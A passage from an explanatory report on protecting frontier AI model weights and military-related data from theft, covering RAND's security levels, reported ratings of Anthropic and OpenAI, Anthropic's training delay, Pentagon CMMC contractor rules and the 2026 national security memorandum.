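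SL3 covers insiders as well as criminals. An insider usually has far less money and skill than a criminal syndicate but already works at the company. RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders and calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level. Linwei Ding, who spent a year uploading Google's files, was such an insider, although he did not take model weights.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed more about the higher levels, especially about measures that would greatly reduce a company's productivity or collaboration. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offers the levels as a rough guide and warns that judging whether a real company meets one is difficult and even controversial.

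### How the main measures work

Anyone who can copy the weights is someone a spy could recruit, threaten or hack. Suppose each such person has a 0.1 percent chance per year of giving a spy a way in. The chance that at least one of them does so depends heavily on how many there are:

1,000 people: 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

30 people: 1 − 0.999³⁰ ≈ 3%

Some of RAND's experts insisted that a company could not keep its weights safe unless it sharply reduced the number of people with access to them, for example to the low tens. Others said that such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable, because researchers use the weights every day. A restricted interface eases this conflict by letting researchers send experiments to a server and get back the results, without giving them a command that copies the weights. RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) requires such an interface, and approval from more than one person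 for sensitive actions.

An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so a hacker abroad can't simply log in. Isolation is not a complete defence, since RAND lists Iran's nuclear programme among the heavily protected organisations that suffered severe breaches. It also conflicts with running a commercial model, which has to answer customers' questions, so even SL5 makes an exception for copies of the weights that serve customers.

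Those copies can be protected by limiting how much data leaves the servers. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, whereas its answers are short pieces of text. Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware lets out no more than 0.4 megabytes per second, roughly enough for 100,000 tokens of text:

time to copy = 2,000,000 MB / 0.4 MB per second = 5 million seconds ≈ 58 days

A thief who used the whole connection would cut off every customer and be noticed at once. One who hid in 1 percent of the traffic would need about 16 years to copy the weights. Storing each weight less precisely could shrink the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, but the theft would still take about four years. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate use, while others thought it ineffective and very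 disruptive. One difficulty is that developers sometimes have to move whole copies, for instance to a cloud provider, and a thief can try to exploit whatever exception allows this.

Encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but an ordinary processor has to decrypt them to use them, so an intruder who controls the server could read them from its memory. Confidential computing closes much of this gap with a processor that decrypts data only inside a protected area that the server's administrators cannot read. Before the key holder releases the decryption key, the processor sends a signed report of the software it is running. If the software differs from the approved version, for example because someone has added a program that copies the weights, the key holder withholds the key.

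RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing should be the next strategic step, although in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use with AI models. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a survey, still listed it among the most important unfinished tasks. It is one of the few SL4 measures that could directly protect a military customer's prompts. In principle, hackers who controlled a cloud platform's management layer, as some reportedly did at Cloud One, would find the prompts encrypted in memory.

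Checks on suppliers matter because a component can arrive already compromised. RAND describes a $180 USB cable that can give someone full remote control of a device. At SL3 a company monitors its whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. At SL4 it also has to audit the code inside the hardware that staff use to reach the weights. At SL5 it may use only equipment and software that it develops itself or obtains from an extremely reliable source. Developers buy most of their advanced chips from a few companies, so they would struggle to meet the SL5 requirement alone.

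A company can also hire people to attack it. An SL2 company needs outside reviews. An SL3 company gives a well-funded elite team access to its designs and code, and has it act as both an outsider and a disloyal employee. An SL4 company continually tries to steal its own weights. These tests find faults but can't show that none remain, and no hired team will have the 1,000 people that RAND imagines behind a top-priority state operation. In Gekker and colleagues' paper, experts ranked better specifications for such tests second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells this kind of testing. They disclosed the conflict of interest, and RAND asked independent reviewers to check for bias.

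Because any of these measures can fail, RAND requires several independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Suppose an attacker has a 30 percent chance of getting through each layer. The chance of reaching the weights is 9 percent with two layers and 0.8 percent with four. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. If one administrator controls all four and there is a 2 percent chance that a spy recruits this person, the administrator is a greater risk to the company than an attacker getting through each layer separately.

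### What SL5 would demand

At SL5, weights that are not serving customers sit on a network with no outside connection. Nobody works near them unsupervised, and even people with approved access can't carry large amounts of data out of the room. The company adds noise and delays to hide signals from its equipment, and makes every answer take the same time, because variations in timing can reveal information. It provides personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material. Engineers are not allowed to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a serious fault that has stopped the service, so customers have to wait.

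RAND said in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. One missing piece is a sealed device that stores a model's weights and runs the model but cannot release the weights. Banks and governments already protect encryption keys with similar devices, called hardware security modules. But keys are tiny, and a module for weights would also have to run a large AI model, which takes far more computing. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked such a module eighth in importance.

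Two projects aim to make SL5 achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), first issued in March and updated in June, adapts the US government's general catalogue of security controls to AI developers' data centres. It contains 43 controls and aims for SL5 protection by 2028 or 2029. The first version concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which companies must plan years ahead. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5 sooner than companies would on their own. Neither document shows that its measures would work against the strongest states, and no company has yet built a complete system to test.

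### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify this, according to Daily Sabah. If the ratings are right, the two companies can probably withstand criminal groups but not a determined state.

In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices, as saying the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

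Neither company disputed the rating in its published reply. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats needed more investment and cooperation between government and industry, according to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

*OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already acknowledged, in its August 2026 risk report, that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. This admission is stronger evidence than the anonymous ratings, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own weaknesses.

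The rating does not necessarily mean that Anthropic broke a promise. In May 2025 Anthropic put into force ASL-3, a standard in its safety policy that is easily confused with RAND's SL3. Under ASL-3, Anthropic promised strong protection against most attempts to steal its weights, but excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable states. SL3 covers insiders without that exception, so a company could keep Anthropic's promise and still fall just short of SL3.

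Other developers also tie security to risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for stronger safeguards for more dangerous models, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels to describe the protection it recommends. RAND criticized such policies in 2024 for naming the attackers a model should withstand without giving a concrete plan for stopping them.

There has been some progress since then. When RAND announced its study in May 2024, it named seven urgent measures, including keeping the weights in a few controlled places and running an insider programme. None was in wide use, although RAND judged all of them feasible within a year. In 2025 Anthropic promised several clearance levels for employees, permissions based on each person's job and regular sweeps of its offices for hidden devices, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices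 for hidden devices*. But progress has been uneven. The speaker in *Security*, an undated talk published by the research group FAR.AI, said that some developers still kept weights on researchers' own computers, which would fail even SL2.

Contractors have been another weak point. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic has since given its own account of what appears to be the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an access key. The route stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. Prompted by an outsider's tip, Anthropic closed the route within 90 minutes of learning of it and said that nobody had taken any weights.

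In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model online after the company had shared them with researchers, and in early 2024 Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. But as of early December 2026 there was no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading closed model, and coverage of the Financial Times report describes a danger of theft rather than an actual one. This is only weakly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public.

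### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, four days before the Financial Times report, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly meant to give the company time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

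Anthropic has built highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models, and plans to move more research into similar environments. It has moved dozens of technical staff to security, safeguards and alignment, and is moving more than 100 others. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Anthropic is also replacing some outside software with its own, partly written by Claude, so that it has to trust fewer suppliers.

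The restricted clusters come closest to what RAND asks for above SL3. The number of fixed issues is weaker evidence of security because it doesn't show how many were serious or how many remain. Amodei said the total was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. An independent test of the new clusters would be better evidence, but Anthropic has not published one.

Some reports confused this delay with others. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes it as a delay to the model's release. The essay says that Anthropic had separately paused the release of some finished models because its filters against misuse were not good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of another. Better filters stop customers from getting dangerous help from a model, but they don't protect the weights from theft, and a thief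 can run the model without the filters.

### What the levels leave out

Even a developer at SL5 could lose information that would help an enemy plan, such as users' conversations, which a military planner would often prefer to the models. RAND deliberately limited its study to the theft of weights, partly because they are easier to protect than many other secrets. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) explains that the main worry behind the recent assessments is the theft of models, not a leak of users' conversations.

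Limiting outgoing data protects model weights because they are enormous, but a military planner can use very small files. At a rate that would take 16 years to copy two terabytes of weights, a thief would need only about eight minutes to copy a two-megabyte report on the conditions in which a model misses vehicles. Someone could also remember the report's main finding and pass it on in conversation.

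RAND's follow-up study, by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, looked at how to protect algorithmic insights, the know-how that makes AI models better or cheaper to train. Unlike weights, this know-how is spread among code, messages, meetings and people's memories. The 20 experts at the study's workshop consistently ranked human spying as the most serious threat. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords, former employees and badly configured systems. For these small secrets, the gap between what a hobbyist and a state can steal is narrower than RAND's table for weights suggests.

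The study's main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it. A company could apply this to military work by keeping test results for the Pentagon's model away from the staff who improve the public one. In the study's view, a company may also reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its know-how only at level 2, so a single rating for the company can hide large differences in how well it protects each.

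The other items a planner might want need different protection again:

- Usage records have to be readable by somebody, whether that is the customer, support staff or people looking for misuse. A company can protect them with strict access rules and early deletion.
- Contracts and delivery dates sit in the email and files of lawyers and sales staff, who have no reason to work on an isolated cluster.
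- Personnel files belong to the human resources department or an outside payroll company. SL5's personal protection for executives would not stop a spy from copying the home addresses of everyone else.

Some of RAND's measures, such as better passwords, an insider-threat programme and quicker security updates, would help with all of these because they protect a company's whole network. But RAND warns that a detailed checklist can draw attention away from an organisation's own needs. A company judged by how well it protects its model weights has an incentive to spend extra money on them, even if protecting its contract files better would make a military customer safer.

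An attacker can also steal a model's weights from systems the developer doesn't run. Claude Gov ran on the Pentagon's networks, so someone who wanted it could have attacked the government's cloud provider instead of Anthropic. RAND treats a copy run by another organisation as a separate environment that needs its own protection, so a developer's overall rating doesn't show whether a customer's copy is safe. The scale doesn't apply to open-weight models, since anyone can download them.

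SL4 or SL5 would still be valuable against an enemy trying to test camouflage or false inputs on the exact model in service. They would help much less against one trying to learn when a ship would sail or which office had started asking about a port.

### The cost of stronger protection

Rosen told the Financial Times that serious protection would mean isolating systems, tightening control over suppliers and limiting employees' access, and that this could slow the development of AI models. RAND likewise says that SL4 requires much greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than the lower levels. Researchers who wait a day for permission to run an experiment may run fewer, and colleagues who can't discuss their work may repeat each other's mistakes. There are no good public figures for how much such measures slow research, and RAND's experts gave widely differing estimates.

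The effect of Anthropic's delay is easier to estimate. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". By his account, the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of the main Chinese companies. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, the six-week delay would use up almost half of its lead.

The same figures can support the opposite conclusion. Suppose the lead over China is nine months and the theft of a model's weights would wipe it out. Six weeks is about 1.4 months, so judged only by that lead, the delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of theft by more than

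1.4 / 9 ≈ 15 percentage points

The true threshold could be higher, because thieves would get one model but not the ability to build the next, and the developer would recover some of its lead. It could also be lower, because the security work would protect later models too, and part of the delay is for alignment. A developer that thinks the risk of theft is only 5 percent can't lower it by 15 points, so it could never reach the threshold. The argument for delay therefore depends mostly on how likely a theft is, and developers know little about that.

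If three American companies have similar models, extra security at one of them also does little to keep the technology from China, because a state can steal from whichever company is easiest to enter. The more secure company protects its own secrets, but its rivals use the six weeks to catch up, so companies have a reason to wait for one another. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*, membership of this industry body allows Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to share information about threats. That can help them notice the same hackers, but it doesn't oblige any of them to slow down.

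Amodei is more optimistic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that good practice by one company spreads because job applicants, customers and journalists begin to expect it elsewhere. But he also wants legislation, which suggests he does not think example alone is enough. Investors did not seem alarmed by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, although they may have risen for other reasons.

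Protecting a military customer's information can slow research less than other security measures do. Keeping contract files in a separate system, for example, does not delay a training run. Deleting usage records early does not either, but it makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic discovered the Iranian handbooks on US warships because it could read what its user had asked. If a company had deleted such requests at once, spies could not have stolen them from its records, but the company would have had no way to warn the Navy.

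## Rules for contractors and help from governments

AI developers mostly decide for themselves how long to keep users' requests and how well to guard them. Federal law doesn't generally require American companies to protect their own secrets from foreign states, but it sets detailed rules for companies that handle the government's secrets. One set covers classified information, and a less strict one covers controlled unclassified information, which far more of the defence industry holds. Whether either set applies depends on what the government has given a company or paid it to make, so a company whose secrets are all its own may be subject to neither.

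### Companies with security clearances

To get permission to hold classified information, a company needs a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor it for a particular piece of work. The DCSA, the agency that counts suspicious contacts, then examines the company. Its senior managers and every employee who will see classified material must obtain personal clearances, and investigators first look into their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. Even then, employees may see only what their work requires. The DCSA oversees roughly 12,500 cleared sites.

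The company also has to disclose foreign shareholders, lenders and income. If a foreign investor holds a small stake, a board resolution that keeps the investor away from classified matters may be enough. If a foreign company owns the business outright, the government may require cleared Americans to run it, so that the owner collects the profits but has almost no say in the work. Investors from Gulf states hold minority stakes in several American AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Stakes like these don't rule out a clearance, but the agency examines them.

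These protections depend on officials classifying information correctly, and they often don't. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that in October 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered a trial of AI tools to help with classification. He complained that outdated procedures lead to wrong classifications and keep useful data out of reach. An Air Force notice in August had reported high error rates, frequent overclassification and a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. If the trial succeeds, the new system will become the department's single reference for all original classification decisions. A spy who could read it would learn which subjects the military considers most sensitive.

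### A drone-software supplier

When the Pentagon wrote its current rules, it estimated that about 80,000 companies would need the level of protection required for controlled unclassified information. Suppose one of them has 15 employees and writes the software a drone uses to recognise vehicles. It is a subcontractor to the drone's manufacturer, which has the contract with the Army.

The Department of War defines controlled unclassified information as information that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or possesses and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect. A broader category, federal contract information, covers anything not meant for publication that the government provides or a company produces under a contract, except simple details such as those needed to process a payment.

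| What the supplier holds | How the rules usually treat it |
|---|---|
| Army test footage and the drone's technical specification | Controlled unclassified information, with 110 security requirements |
| Ordinary progress emails about the contract | Federal contract information, with 15 basic requirements |
| Recognition software it wrote at its own expense before the contract | Neither |
| Home addresses of its engineers | Neither |

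An enemy planner might want everything in this table. These rules give the engineers' addresses no special protection because the company doesn't hold them for the government, but D'iu's handlers collected the addresses of Palantir's staff.

The 110 requirements come from SP 800-171, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They include two-step login, encryption of controlled files on laptops, access logs, staff training, checks on visitors and wiping old disks. The supplier must also write a security plan that describes its computers, how it protects them and how they connect to other systems. If it stores controlled files with a cloud service, that service must meet government security standards.

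The Pentagon scores companies by starting at 110 and subtracting one, three or five points for each requirement they miss, depending on its importance. Suppose the supplier meets 100 of the requirements. Of the ten it misses, four are worth five points, three are worth three and three are worth one:

score = 110 − (4 × 5) − (3 × 3) − (3 × 1) = 78

The pass mark is 88, so the supplier fails despite meeting 91 percent of the requirements. If it fixes the seven more important faults, its score rises to 107, and it can usually pass on condition that it fixes the other three within 180 days. Until then, a hacker could use its list of unfixed faults to decide where to start.

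A supplier that discovers a break-in must report it to the Pentagon within 72 hours, according to *Pentagon To Officially Implement CMMC 2.0 Requirements In Contracts By Nov. 10*, published by Mondaq. The supplier must also keep copies of the affected computers for 90 days in case investigators want them. Quick reports could let the Army change a schedule or warn other suppliers. But the 72 hours start when the company notices the break-in, and the Russian hackers described in the 2022 advisory sometimes kept their access for six months or more.

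### The suspended inspections

Contractors have had to meet the 110 requirements since the end of 2017, but the Pentagon mostly accepted their word that they did. In 2020 it announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, to verify compliance. Companies that handle only federal contract information need Level 1, and those that handle controlled information usually need Level 2. Level 3 adds requirements for the most sensitive programmes. Federal regulations divide CMMC's introduction into four phases (SmallGovCon, *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, 2026).

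| Phase | Planned start | Main addition | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Companies assess themselves at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Outside assessors check Level 2 | Suspended |
| 3 | 10 November 2027 | Government assessors check Level 3 | Depends on the review |
| 4 | 10 November 2028 | The rules apply to all relevant contracts | Depends on the review |

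On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase 2, which would have made an independent assessment a condition of winning contracts that involve controlled information (Holland & Knight, 2026). The drone supplier therefore still assesses itself every three years, and a manager confirms each year that it complies. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 because the costs were prohibitive, especially for small businesses, and there were too few assessors to finish the work by November (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026).

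The department had reason to expect the shortage. In March the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, had recommended that the department identify outside factors that could significantly affect the programme and plan for them, and the department had agreed. The number of assessors is one such factor, because they are private companies.

A second memorandum in July told officials to remove requirements for outside and government assessments from new tenders and, in some circumstances, from existing contracts, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). Another on 3 September repeated the instruction about outside assessors. A task force has reviewed the programme and by late October had outlined short- and medium-term improvements, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The Pentagon can still do some assessments itself, but most suppliers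 again assess their own security.

### The cost to small firms and the problem of self-assessment

According to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*, Lyndon Lattie told a House subcommittee on 18 November that his five-person company, SmartCert, had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for Level 2, hire an outside assessor and fix any faults. That is about $40,000 per employee, or $13,000 per employee for each of the three years a certificate lasts. The quote overstates the cost of the inspection itself, because some of the money would pay for security that a company with controlled information already needs. Even so, a firm that wins one modest military contract every few years might sensibly give up defence work.

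Lattie argued that the Pentagon should mark controlled information more clearly, without weakening the rules, so that fewer companies have to pay to protect it. Witnesses said that unclear markings lead companies to protect a whole package of documents when only a small part of it is sensitive. Davies's office also said, in a post quoted by DefenseScoop, that inconsistent marking had caused "operational friction" and that industry wanted officials to mark individual parts of a document.

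That would also improve secrecy, because a thief can't steal a file from a supplier that never received it. But Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told the subcommittee that she couldn't remove sensitive details from engineering drawings without also removing information a heat-treatment company needs to do its job. Other witnesses proposed secure online workspaces where suppliers could use such files without storing them. Giddens thought this would help, though a machine shop would still need some printed drawings.

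Self-assessment is cheaper, but it gives a company an incentive to rate itself well. On 3 November 2026 two related aerospace companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle claims that they had billed the government while failing to meet its security requirements. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the Justice Department alleged that the failures lasted from January 2018 to October 2024. It said the companies had lacked security plans for much of that time, submitted inaccurate assessments and stored engineering documents with a cloud service they had not properly checked. Some of their work was for the Missile Defense Agency. The department did not allege any theft, and a settlement is not a finding of liability.

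Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) explains that a whistleblower, ILC's former director of cybersecurity, started the case. Ten days later Johnson Controls agreed to pay $5 million over similar allegations, which two whistleblowers had raised. The law under which they sued gives whistleblowers a share of any money the government recovers. These cases show that lying in a self-assessment can be expensive, but exposure depends on an employee who knows about security and is willing to sue, and a 15-person supplier may have no such employee.

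NCMBC's *CMMC Updates*, a paper from a North Carolina centre that helps firms win military contracts, argues that with the outside inspections gone, enforcement depends more heavily on whether these signed self-assessments are accurate. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, defends the use of private inspectors and says the programme is the opposite of bureaucracy, though it accepts that some paperwork and cost are unnecessary. Both the Cyber AB and Redspin, an assessment company, have an interest in the inspections returning. A Redspin survey found that most contractors were still pursuing Level 2 certification or already had it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*.

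A more basic objection is that a company can follow the paperwork and still have poor security. Davies told reporters that handling federal data properly doesn't necessarily make a small manufacturer resilient against attacks. There is little public evidence of how much certification lowers the chance of a break-in. It probably helps more against hackers looking for easy targets than against a state that has chosen a particular company.

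### Where AI fits badly

If the drone supplier trains its model on the Army's controlled footage, the footage carries a marking but the trained weights, which are a file of numbers, do not. It is not obvious whether the weights count as controlled information, but there is good reason to treat them that way. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got a language model to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training text word for word. A vision model is less likely to reproduce the Army's pictures, but its weights would still help an enemy hide vehicles from the model.

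Treating the weights as controlled information would solve only part of the problem. The 110 requirements protect files on a company's computers, so they don't cover a copy of the model on a drone that comes down behind enemy lines. They restrict who may use a system but not how much a model may reveal in its answers to a permitted user. They also contain nothing like the limits RAND proposes on how fast data can leave a server, because the documents they were written to protect are small.

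The rules may not apply to a commercial AI developer at all. If it trains a model at its own expense on public and licensed data, the government neither made nor paid for the model, so the weights are not controlled information. The Pentagon's security clause also exempts standard products that a company sells to everyone. When the military installs a model on a classified network, that network's rules protect the military's copy and the prompts. They don't automatically cover the original on the developer's servers, where a spy could learn much of what the military's copy would reveal.

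The rules reach some AI developers indirectly, through their customers. An engineer at a defence contractor who pastes a controlled specification into an unapproved chatbot may put the contractor in breach of its obligations, even though the chatbot's developer has broken no rule. In an August 2026 survey by the compliance company CyberSheath, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, more than eight in ten contractors said that the Pentagon's procurement rules should apply to the outside firms that manage their security, and 58 percent said the rules should cover other technology providers.

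### What Congress ordered

Congress tried to deal with AI separately in the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which President Trump signed in December 2025. Section 1512 required the Pentagon to write, within 180 days, a security policy for the AI systems it uses. The policy must cover threats such as tampering with models, data leaks, copying a model through its answers and attacks through suppliers.

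Section 1513 orders the Pentagon to write physical and cyber security requirements for the AI it buys, including protection for weights, source code, algorithms and data. The requirements are to cover disloyal employees, poisoned data and theft, and to be strictest for the most capable systems. The Pentagon is supposed to put them into its contracts, and Congress suggested it could do this by extending CMMC. For the first time, a developer that sells to the Pentagon would have to protect its own model to a government standard, even if no controlled information had gone into it.

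The law asked the Pentagon to report to Congress on both sections during the summer of 2026, but there is little public evidence of its progress. The July suspension halted much of the programme that Congress had suggested extending. On 27 October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, asked an advisory board to study how commercial AI and cloud companies get onto classified networks, including whether the existing procurement rules suit them, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. Since the Pentagon is still asking this, it has probably not settled which security terms to impose on these companies.

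The board will also consider whether one security approval could be valid across all the armed services. This would spare developers from repeating a slow process for each service, but any mistake in the approval would affect every service at once.

### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in national security. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to help protect the most advanced American AI. The partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence, joint practice attacks, help with vetting staff, better security at data centres and the kind of technical support the government gives defence contractors. Agencies also had to agree on basic security practices for AI.

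Vetting is the security task that a developer is least able to do alone. The developer can check an applicant's degree and former employers, but only the government can check whether the applicant's contacts appear in intelligence files. Anthropic has already had applicants with false identities, and government checks might identify a few more.

The same memorandum directs agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay" and to close the gap between what the public can use and what officials can. Agencies must also set up exchanges for sharing AI models and data with one another. Each step puts more copies of sensitive material in more places, and an exchange that serves many agencies would be an attractive target. The memorandum also calls for rigorous security testing, but testers and users will disagree about how long to hold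 a model back for it.

The memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its new policy, which demands that no company be able to disable or alter a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, for example to keep sharing intelligence about threats. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, a fellow and former NSA official, says that the government depends on AI it does not own and uses contracts and security partnerships to gain influence over the companies that make it. Nguyen wants Congress to write the memorandum's main elements into law so that they don't depend on the executive branch alone.

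This mixture of help and pressure may deter the companies that most need help. A developer that lets officials examine its data centres and advise on its staff reveals a great deal to a customer with which it may be arguing over contract terms. The government called Anthropic a supply-chain risk in the same year that it offered developers protection. The memorandum also includes a plan for a reserve of outside AI experts who would help the government when needed. A law firm's analysis published by Mondaq raises the related worry that membership might become an unwritten condition of doing business with the Pentagon.

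The 120 days ended on 3 October. Little is public about which companies have joined a partnership or what they receive, but that may be because such work is normally secret and the memorandum itself has a classified annex.

### Briefings, clearances and the July hearing

The former officials who testified to the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July wanted the government to go further, according to SecurityLab, a Russian security-news site. Frank Cilluffo, who served in George W. Bush's administration, said that counterintelligence has to change because foreign services now target companies that build the most powerful AI models as well as government secrets. H. R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that the country had moved so many people to counterterrorism after 2001 that it watched Chinese spying less closely. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, said that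 US intelligence services now have to protect private laboratories, chip makers and software companies as well as government offices.

SecurityLab adds that federal agencies had received extra duties to protect American quantum research, but the United States still had no counterintelligence programme designed for the AI industry. The memorandum's partnerships could grow into one. In the published accounts, the witnesses describe a general failure and give no example of an AI developer's secrets reaching a foreign army.

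In a survey by Gekker and colleagues, AI security experts ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI as the top priority, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents. The paper proposes classified briefings for AI developers, vetting adapted to people with access to sensitive AI, and public money for protection that no company could justify commercially.

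Suppose an American agency learns that a foreign intelligence service has recruited someone at a cleaning company that serves a developer's offices. The agency can't email this to the developer, but it can brief the head of security if that person has a clearance. The developer can then change its cleaners. However, the head of security can't explain the decision to colleagues without a clearance, and a sudden change may warn the foreign service that it has a leak. The agency may therefore say nothing, or give advice too vague to act on.

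The FBI had trouble linking hacked companies to Transportation Command, which is a reason for developers to share more as well. An agency that sees whom foreign hackers are targeting could warn a developer sooner if it had a list of the developer's military work.

### Prosecutors

The Justice Department reportedly disbanded the Disruptive Technology Strike Force, one of the government's main groups for prosecuting technology theft, while the White House was promising developers more help. The Justice and Commerce departments set up the strike force in 2023 to stop China, Russia, Iran and other rivals from illegally acquiring sensitive technology. It brought together prosecutors, FBI agents and export-control investigators, and it coordinated the charges against Linwei Ding, the Google engineer. The Justice Department also has a new task force, but it's unclear how much of the old group's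 work and expertise will survive.

The loss of the strike force may matter less than it seems when the spying is meant to inform military planning. A prosecution months after a theft can punish the thief and deter others, but it can't make a stolen schedule secret again. The strike force also dealt largely with technology that rivals wanted to copy or buy, and the FBI can still arrest people such as D'iu without it.

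### Other countries

Canada is introducing a programme similar to CMMC on a later timetable. According to MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026), suppliers on some Canadian defence contracts have had to assess themselves against 13 security controls since the summer of 2026. From the spring of 2027, some contracts will require an outside assessment against 98 controls. Britain's Ministry of Defence introduced a scheme with four levels and outside assessors in 2025. A company that supplies several allies may therefore need an outside assessment for Canadian or British contracts while the Pentagon accepts its self-assessment.

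The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and the physical infrastructure it depends on. This requirement is based on what the model can do and applies whether or not the developer has a government contract, so it covers commercial developers that the American rules can miss. But the act leaves codes and standards to define "adequate". It also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it protects the commercial model better than the military version that an enemy may want to study.

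### Whether government help makes developers a bigger target

The more closely a developer works with the military, the more it knows that an enemy wants to learn. Its cleared staff know about military projects, and its security team knows which foreign operations the Americans have detected. Palantir seems to have attracted D'iu's handlers because it was helping Ukraine. But the leading developers were already targets because of their models, so refusing a government briefing would not make foreign services lose interest.

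The answer depends on whether the extra protection outweighs the extra attention. Suppose a developer faces two serious attempts a year, each with a 10 percent chance of success, and that government help lowers this to 4 percent but doubles the number of attempts:

without help: 1 − 0.9² = 19%

with help: 1 − 0.96⁴ ≈ 15%

The developer is slightly safer with help, but it would be worse off if attempts tripled, because the chance of at least one success would rise to 22 percent. These figures are invented, and nobody outside the intelligence services could supply real ones. They also don't measure how harmful each success is, and a spy who gets into a developer with closer military ties may find more.

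Vetting also creates files that spies want. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers whom officials linked to China had stolen background-check records on about 21.5 million people from its personnel agency. The records covered debts, relatives abroad, drug use and past relationships, which someone recruiting spies would otherwise have to discover one person at a time. If the government vets AI developers' staff, it will collect the same details about them, and spies could steal those details without breaking into the developer.

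## What security costs in openness and collaboration

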